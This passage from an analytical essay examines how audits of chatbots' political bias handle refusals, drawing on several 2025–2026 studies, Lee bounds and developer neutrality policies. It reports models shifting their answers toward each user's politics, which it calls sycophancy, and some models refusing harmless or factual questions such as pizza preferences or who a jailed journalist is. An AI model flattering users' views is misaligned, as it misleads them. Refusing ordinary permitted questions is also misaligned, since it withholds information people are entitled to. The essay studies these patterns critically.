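Lee bounds, which the economist David Lee proposed in 2009, are narrower because they add the assumption that changing the user from conservative to liberal can either add answers or remove them, but can't add some and remove others. If that holds, every conversation in which the system answered the user it answers less often would also have got an answer with the other user. Only the extra answers to the other user can distort the comparison.

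Mistral answered 31 per cent of the strong liberals' questions and 9 per cent of the strong conservatives', so about 70 per cent of its answers to liberals are surplus. Nobody knows which ones, so the researcher calculates the gap between the two groups of users twice. Removing the 70 per cent with the highest scores gives a gap of 1.15, and removing the 70 per cent with the lowest scores gives 2.19. The true gap should lie between these.

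| System | Answered strong liberals | Answered strong conservatives | Lee bounds on the gap | Worst-case bounds on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 76% | 3.53 to 3.66 | 1.47 to 4.89 |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 16% | 7.77 to 8.39 | −6.26 to 9.51 |
| Mistral | 31% | 9% | 1.15 to 2.19 | −7.11 to 8.88 |
| Grok | 24% | 14% | 3.32 to 4.61 | −7.67 to 8.58 |
| Claude | 5% | 35% | −0.43 to 4.57 | −7.95 to 8.13 |

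On abortion, only GPT-5.5's tendency to follow the user holds in the worst case. Under Lee's assumption, the tendency also holds for DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral, though only barely for Mistral, whose 95 per cent confidence interval starts at 0.02. On Catalan independence, it holds in the worst case for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, and under Lee's assumption for Mistral.

Claude's apparent movement towards the user on abortion fails both tests, as does Grok's on Catalan independence, where it answered 56 per cent of the questions from strong supporters of Spanish unity and 5 per cent of those from strong supporters of independence. In both cases there is good evidence that the system answered one side more often, but not that it adjusted its position to suit the user.

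Lee's assumption is hard to defend fully in this experiment. All 50 conversations of one type use the same user messages, so whether the system answers in a given one depends largely on chance. There is little reason to think that the conversations it would answer for a conservative are a subset of those it would answer for a liberal. The bounds are also useful only for estimating what a system would say if it never refused. The refusal rate and the average of the answers given are enough to describe what users were told.

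### Judges from the systems under test

The two judges put 93.9 per cent of the answers in the same category. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.885. Their scores on the 0-to-10 scales correlated at 0.923. The main analysis excludes answers they categorized differently.

Both judges were also among the six systems under test, so each helped classify its own answers. Timoneda recalculated the results with each judge alone, and the main findings on abortion and Catalan independence held, though Claude's refusal rate on abortion was 87 per cent with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 92 per cent with Claude. This check would not reveal a mistake that both judges make.

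The comparison with a human is more limited. Before the main study, Timoneda had scored 700 abortion answers by hand, all from an earlier GPT release. The judges set aside 555 of these as refusals or as answers they disagreed about. On the other 145, their scores correlated with the hand scores at 0.74 and were within one point of them 78 per cent of the time. The earlier release never argued for restricting abortion, so the comparison doesn't show how well the judges score answers like Grok's.

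Of the 555 answers that the judges set aside as refusals, 347 had a hand score of 5, 203 had a 6 and five had a 7. A human reader therefore saw a slight lean towards legal abortion in more than a third of these answers, where the judges mostly saw no position. The comparison does not show whether people would draw the line between a balanced view and a refusal where the judges drew it.

The judges saw each answer without the question, which made one-word replies hard to score. When pressed to say whether Nazism was evil or not, Gemma answered "Yes". On a scale where 10 is the strongest condemnation, one judge often scored this as 5 and the other as 0. Gemma's average at that point in the conversation was 5.26, which made it look neutral about Nazism. Timoneda rescored the short answers in context, which raised the average to 10.

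### Refusing to take sides on pizza

The pizza question tested whether the systems hold back only on politics. When users had already said whether they liked pineapple on pizza, every system moved towards their preference. Timoneda concludes that restraint on political topics is a policy and that the systems can accommodate users when nothing is at stake.

The default answers from Claude and Grok support this. When the user gave no introduction, Claude refused the first question about abortion 100 per cent of the time and the first question about pizza only 3 per cent of the time. Grok refused them 98 and 0 per cent of the time.

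By contrast, the other heavy refusers also refused the pizza question. Without an introduction, Mistral refused it 89 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 90 per cent and Gemma 97 per cent. All three refused the abortion question every time in the same condition. Some of their refusals on abortion may therefore come from a general habit of not claiming personal views on any subject.

The pizza figures are too unreliable to establish a general habit. The judges often disagreed about whether a light-hearted non-answer about toppings expresses a view. With GPT-5.5 as the only judge, DeepSeek's refusal rate was 18 per cent and Gemma's was 60 per cent. The published rates imply that the two judges agreed on only about ten of DeepSeek's 50 answers, and that nine of those ten were refusals. Timoneda draws no conclusions from the pizza figures. A better test would use many harmless questions and human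 coders.

### The user a model infers

A model told nothing about the user may still respond as if it were talking to a particular kind of person. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models on survey questions, including the 500 Pew questions with the largest gaps between Democrats and Republicans. They used the OpinionQA study's distance measure to see which party's supporters each answer was closer to.

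By default, the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the 500 questions. Törnberg and Schimmel then added a sentence before each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model, and all six models were closer to Republicans on most questions. When the sentence named a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose to between 85 and 93 per cent.

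An audit that reports the closest group under the default prompt covers only one kind of conversation. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94 per cent of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. For the 30 most partisan questions, they also asked which answer the asker wanted to hear. The models picked the answer Democrats favoured 75 per cent of the time by default, 87 per cent with the progressive sentence and 19 per cent with the conservative one.

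A model might also interpret "as a conservative Republican" as a request for a conservative answer, in which case its response would be weaker evidence of how it treats conservative users. Törnberg and Schimmel doubt that this is the whole explanation, partly because the models that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest right. But a similar pattern would appear if all six models had given conservative answers as requested, because those that started further left had further to move.

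The users in Timoneda's conversations only expressed opinions, so an instruction is a less likely explanation there. GPT-5.5's first answer on abortion averaged 6.79 by default. Over all three attempts, its answers averaged 8.40 with strong liberals and 4.82 with strong conservatives. The shift from the default was slightly larger with strong conservatives, but it only brought GPT-5.5 to the middle of the scale. Such a system could be closest to liberals or moderates, depending on the user.

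Törnberg and Schimmel did not count refusals as a separate outcome. In this part of the study, they dropped the 5.5 per cent of replies from which they couldn't read an answer, so the results don't show whether the models became more or less willing to answer. They also compared the models only with the two parties' supporters, so the models may have been closer to moderates than to either group.

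### Few refusals in writing tasks

People also use chatbots to write about politics, and chatbots rarely refuse these requests. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six models Swedish-language writing tasks shortly before Sweden's election in September 2026. They combined 107 policy proposals, such as adopting the euro, with 77 kinds of text, from speeches to research papers. Each prompt had three versions: one neutral, one asking why the proposal is a good idea, and one asking why it is a bad idea.

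Of 146,350 usable replies, 1,301 were refusals, or 0.9 per cent. The rate was highest for DeepSeek, at 2.9 per cent, and lowest for Mistral, at 0.1 per cent. Another 1,952 replies were blank, most of them from DeepSeek after it reached the length limit. Even if every blank reply had been a refusal, the overall rate would have been 2.2 per cent.

Most of the models differ from Timoneda's, but both studies used Grok 4.3. It refused 85 per cent of the time when users asked for its view on abortion and 0.7 per cent in the Swedish tasks. The topics and languages also differ, but the kind of request is probably the main reason for the gap. A model can write a speech in favour of the euro for a user without claiming a view of its own. Two-thirds of the Swedish prompts also specified which side to argue.

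The studies count refusals differently, however. Bruinsma and colleagues put balanced or purely descriptive texts in a "neutral/ambivalent" category and keep "refusal" for replies that avoid the task. In Timoneda's study, a text that sets out both sides and endorses neither would be a refusal. The 0.9 per cent refusal rate therefore shows that models rarely decline to write, but they may avoid taking sides more often.

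In response to the neutral prompts, OpenAI's GPT Chat Latest wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok did so on only 9, and wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour on 50. When asked directly about abortion, however, GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position and Grok usually refused. A ranking of systems by how much they hedge could therefore reverse between a direct question and an essay, although the OpenAI models in the two studies may not be the same.

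The neutral prompts may have encouraged texts in favour. One example asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which implies a side. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal under these prompts. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made the classifications, and Bruinsma and colleagues had not finished checking them against human coding.

The comparison between the models and Sweden's eight parliamentary parties left out refusals and scored neutral texts as 0, on a scale from −2 for complete opposition to 2 for complete support. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but none of the gaps between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For GPT Chat Latest, the Social Democrats' lead over the Centre Party was less than 0.001.

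The parties' positions could only be −2, −1, 1 or 2, so scoring neutral texts as 0 places them closer to parties with mild positions, as the filled-in midpoints did on Smartvote. GPT Chat Latest, which wrote the most neutral texts, had the smallest difference between its nearest and furthest party, at 0.26 compared with 0.43 for Grok. The study does not report how far an always-neutral text would be from each party, so some of the Social Democrats' small lead could reflect milder positions in the voter guides.

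## Whether declining to take sides is itself a position

When scripted users asked for a view on abortion, several chatbots usually declined to give one. The OpinionQA paper holds that any response, including a refusal, encodes an opinion. Others see declining as following a rule of conduct, like the one that stops a civil servant from telling the public how she votes. An audit that compares chatbots with human groups should include refusals if they are positions, but leave them off the scale of opinions if they follow from a rule about the job.

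### What silence can convey

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that nobody can avoid taking a position on a political topic. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so it puts some values ahead of others. They also argue that there is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are a political position too. Staying silent implicitly favours the stronger side. In an international conflict, for example, a neutral stance often benefits the stronger nation.

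If moderation is a position like any other, a model that declines to answer hasn't taken that position, which is a reason not to score its refusal at the midpoint of the scale.

The argument about inaction depends on what the silent party could have done. A neutral country could have sent weapons or imposed sanctions, whereas a chatbot asked about a tax cannot vote, and the user can look for opinions elsewhere. Its silence would matter more if many people relied on it for political information. In *AI's Political Architecture* (2025), Stanford political economist Andrew Hall cites his own survey, which estimated that one in five Americans already ask ChatGPT about politics. He also writes that neutrality inherently favours the status quo and may suppress new ideas. Harrison raises the same concern about chatbots in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025).

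But favouring the status quo is different from being moderate, because existing policy is left-wing on some issues and right-wing on others. If a chatbot's silence on abortion protected current law, it would help keep abortion legal in one country and illegal in another. Neither Hall nor Fisher and colleagues measured whether silence has this effect on users. The models that habitually voted no in Swiss referendums are a clearer case of favouring the status quo.

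Silence and both-sides answers convey that a question is open. In February 2024, someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. As Hall recounts, it replied that both were bad and that each person should decide. Treating that question as open was a judgement, and a bad one. Developers make a similar judgement whenever they choose which subjects a model should avoid. A model that declines to discuss abortion but answers directly on climate change reflects a view about which questions are open to reasonable disagreement. People on either side of the abortion debate could share that view.

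### Reticence as part of a job

A civil servant who won't say what she thinks of a new tax reveals nothing about her opinion of it, provided that she would have declined whatever her opinion was. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds of a claim, makes this condition exact:

odds that she opposes the tax, after she declines = odds before × P(declines if opposed) / P(declines if in favour)

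Suppose an official declines to say whether she supports a tax. If she always declines such questions, her silence doesn't change the odds that she opposes it. But if officials who oppose the tax decline 90 per cent of the time and those who favour it decline 30 per cent of the time, her silence changes even odds to three to one that she opposes it. A language model may have no hidden opinion, but the same reasoning applies to the answer it would have given if it had not refused.

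*Partisan Animosity and America* reports that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents agree that political scientists should remain neutral when they talk to the public about American politics. People who disagree about policy can evidently agree that members of this profession should not take sides.

*Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new, argues that chatbots should never express personal opinions, and that declining to give one on most political questions is a reasonable choice for a mainstream product. In the essay's test of 62 political statements, GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 and responded directly to five, while GPT-3.5 declined on 33 and responded directly to 24. The refusals include replies that described the opposing views or reported what economists or scientists think.

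One reader objected that a model trained to withhold its opinions would keep the same slant in its explanations. The scripted conversations support this, since DeepSeek often leaned towards the user before refusing the direct question. A model can therefore follow an even-handed rule against giving opinions and still favour one side in the rest of the conversation.

### Withheld facts and a question about two candidates

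The comparison with a civil servant applies when a model withholds opinions, but not when it withholds facts. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four models developed in China and five developed in the United States. The questions came from events the Chinese government had censored on social media, Wikipedia pages it had blocked, and events in Human Rights Watch reports. Pan and Xu asked most of the models each question in 100 separate conversations.

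When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. In one typical refusal, ChatGLM apologised and said that as an AI assistant it could only provide objective information. A neutral official might say the same, but many of the questions asked for objective information, such as who the arrested journalist Gao Yu is.

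Pan and Xu checked whether the Chinese models were more likely to refuse questions of every kind. On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was much smaller. The language of the questions, Chinese or English, also mattered less than the developer's country. ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models, and the version tested was released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Those rules ban, among other things, content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity.

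The study is observational, so it can't establish that the rules caused the refusals. Its keyword filter also counted short replies such as "I do not know", some of which may have reflected ignorance. Even so, a general reluctance to answer doesn't easily explain why the refusals were concentrated on sensitive subjects. When a model won't say who an imprisoned dissident is, it leaves the official account unchallenged. Such refusals are stronger evidence that silence can favour the powerful than the general argument about inaction, and they have nothing to do with moderate opinions.

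An example from the 2024 US presidential election is harder to interpret. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) used chatbot replies collected almost daily during the campaign. One prompt asked the models to predict the percentage of voters in an exit poll who would report a favourable opinion of a candidate. Claude 3 Haiku declined to answer about Kamala Harris, often on the grounds that it aimed to avoid partisan predictions, but it answered the same question about Donald Trump. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave no usable forecast for either candidate.

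The prompt asked for a prediction about voters, so answering it would not have meant supporting anyone. A rule against election forecasts should have covered both candidates, so it can't by itself explain Claude's replies. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the refusals may depend on something about the candidate or on features of the prompt. Timing is one possible reason, since Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku in March 2024, four months before Harris became a candidate, and the refusal describes the poll question as "hypothetical". The model is now old, and one pair of names is too little evidence of a general political lean.

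### Ways of approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They describe eight ways developers can approximate it rather than give up on it. Four of these concern a single reply.

| Type of reply | What the model does | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to respond | Frustrates users and may keep useful information from them |
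| Avoidance | Gives related information without answering | Can confuse users, and a bare fact may look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | Sets out all the reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and weak ones may seem as credible as strong ones |
| Output transparency | Gives a biased answer and labels it as biased | The answer may influence users despite the label |

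Audits often merge these categories. Timoneda's conversation study, for example, would count the first three as refusals, although a user learns much more from a survey of the arguments than from an apology.

The other four approximations concern whole systems. A developer can make a model respond in the same way to every user, have it mirror each user's politics, or publish its biases. The fourth relies on competition between many systems with different leanings. Mirroring is an odd kind of neutrality, because it treats users equally only in the sense that everyone hears their own side. Törnberg and Schimmel call much the same behaviour sycophancy.

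Fisher and colleagues also tested older models. GPT-4o gave several views on 99.3 per cent of political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without acknowledging any bias about 21 per cent of the time. On questions about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where the researchers wanted direct answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views 68.8 per cent of the time and avoided the question another 16.7 per cent of the time. Scoring these replies at the midpoint would make Claude appear only moderately supportive of human rights.

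The researchers chose the desired type of reply for each subject. GPT-4o labelled the replies, including its own, and a human check of only 15 replies from each set of questions found 75 per cent agreement. The percentages are therefore rough, but they show how far a habit of balance can extend beyond disputes in which both sides have wide support.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for and measure

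OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the rules of the February 2025 version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. They include assuming an objective point of view, presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, and treating no topic as off limits, apart from what the safety rules exclude.

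The first two rules are user-level defaults, which users could override by explicitly asking under the April 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI has since revised the document, but a default of this kind fits a role better than a political position, because a user can switch it off by asking, while a person with moderate views on abortion still holds them after a friend asks for a one-sided speech.

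OpenAI also tests its models for political bias, and in October 2025 it reported that GPT-5 was less biased than any of its earlier models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). The test counts refusing political requests as one of five kinds of bias, so OpenAI treats a refusal as a possible failure of neutrality. An audit that drops refusals would miss this kind of failure.

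Anthropic published its own test a month later in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The stated aim is even-handedness, which means treating opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. According to Fortune (2025), Claude's standing instructions are to avoid offering unsolicited political opinions and to be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by stating a view so well that its supporters would recognise it as their own.

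eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair request help from opposing political perspectives. An AI grader judges whether the replies are equally good, whether they acknowledge other perspectives, and whether the model refused. The separate count of refusals matters because a model that refused every request would have treated the two sides alike.

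Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. All of these models now have successors. The differences among the top four are too small to mean much, especially because the choice of grader affects the scores. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude and GPT-5 sometimes graded the same pairs of replies differently, and Claude's grades seemed to depend more on whether the two replies were comparable in substance and presentation.

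Fortune reports that Claude had a low refusal rate in this test, but a later Claude model nearly always refused in the scripted conversations about abortion. The kind of request could explain the difference, as with the Swedish writing tasks. Anthropic's prompts include requests for essays, humour and analysis, while the scripted users asked for Claude's own view.

Models do not reliably follow their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against published rules. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent and scored lower on avoiding political manipulation, although OpenAI's models did better on presenting varied political opinions. GPT-5.5 later took a position in nearly all of the scripted abortion conversations, despite the default of objectivity. Auditors should therefore measure a model's behaviour before attributing its refusals to a policy.

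### How people judge neutral answers

Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the political slant of the answers. Harrison reports that both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the questions.

When the researchers also told models to take a neutral stance, the answers used words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance" more often. People saw less slant in these answers, trusted them more and were more willing to use the models that wrote them. In a later analysis, Hall found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted than to answers they saw as slanted towards either party. Some people may call an answer unslanted because they like it, which would exaggerate this pattern. The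 experiment with neutral instructions is better evidence because the researchers themselves changed the answers.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* measured how much approval an answer loses by presenting both sides. Stray, Yang and colleagues collected 200 prompts on 20 divisive US issues, based on Reddit posts that ranged from neutral to highly charged. For each prompt they generated eight replies. Five were the default replies of different models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, one arguing for each side and one giving each side a short paragraph. Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and rated one reply on each, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

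| Reply | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Gives both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Grok's default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Replacing a one-sided answer with a both-sides answer lowered approval by only 0.06 among people who agreed with the one-sided answer and raised it by 0.21 among people who disagreed. On these figures, a one-sided answer would have higher average approval only if more than about 78 per cent of the audience agreed with it. Approval of Grok's default replies was as even across the two groups as approval of the both-sides answers, but it was lower in both groups. For this reason, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* defines neutrality as the highest approval that two sides can give equally, not just equal approval.

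Some people objected strongly to balanced answers, which the averages don't show. Conservatives' approval fell by 26 points when an answer on abortion presented both sides instead of arguing theirs, and liberals' approval fell by 14 points on shifting police funding to social services. One participant objected to a both-sides answer on school vouchers, saying there were no other perspectives to consider. People who feel this way see presenting the other side at all as a political act. Stray and colleagues acknowledge a related criticism, that equal treatment in an unequal society can reproduce the status quo. They answer that equal approval gives a minority more weight than its numbers would, and that people often disagree about which side has more power.

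These ways of judging neutrality can give very different results for the same company's models. Grok 4 scored well on even-handedness in Anthropic's test, but respondents in Hall's survey rated Grok the most left-leaning. In the approval study, Grok 4.1 was the only model whose default replies didn't lean liberal on average. The results may differ partly because the versions of Grok differed, but the tests also measure different things. A model can write equally good essays for two opposing users and still lean to one side when someone asks a neutral question.

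### Whether moderates like balanced answers more than others do

The evidence suggests that balanced answers appeal to people well beyond moderates. In the approval study, people on opposite sides of an issue gave the both-sides answer almost the same rating, so they can't all have approved of it for matching their own view of the policy. Even if balanced answers appealed mainly to moderates, a chatbot could satisfy moderates' preference about how it should behave without sharing their views on taxes or abortion.

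Neither study establishes how moderates compare with everyone else. Hall reports results for independents, but many independents lean towards a party and plenty of moderates belong to one. The approval study's main results group people by their position on each issue. Participants also reported their ideology, and the researchers have released the data, so someone could check whether self-described moderates approved of both-sides answers more than liberals and conservatives did.

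A better test would add refusals and answers that endorse a compromise, such as legal abortion up to a certain week, both of which the study left out. If moderates preferred the compromise while people of all views accepted the both-sides answer, that would show that the two differ, even though audits often put both at the midpoint. Including refusals would show whether people who like balanced answers also like refusals. Stray and colleagues expect that they might not, since a refusal can be free of slant without winning much approval.

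### Even and uneven refusals

The strongest evidence that refusals favour a side is a difference in refusal rates between matched requests. Suppose an auditor writes 100 pairs of requests for the best case for a policy, one for a left-wing policy and one for its right-wing counterpart, and gives them to two models.

| | Refuses the left-wing request | Refuses the right-wing request | Overall refusal rate |
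|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| Model B | 5 | 35 | 20% |

An audit would find no difference between the models if it reported only the overall refusal rate or scored every refusal at the midpoint. Model A's refusals don't show which side it would favour if it answered. But if they fall on the same 20 topics for both sides, they might show which subjects its developer considers too contentious.

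Model B's refusals depend on the political side of the request. Suppose it refused both requests in two pairs, only the left-wing request in three, and only the right-wing request in 33. If each of the 36 one-sided refusals were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a million tries. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but a rule against abusive content could produce the same numbers if the right-wing requests were harsher or asked for more extreme policies. To rule this out, the auditor would have to use requests that match in tone and extremity and differ only in side, as the election prompt did by swapping one candidate's name for the other's.

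Even when a comparison is well matched, a difference doesn't show which side the model agrees with. In the scripted abortion conversations, Claude took a position most often with strongly conservative users, but its positions were on average more moderate than theirs.
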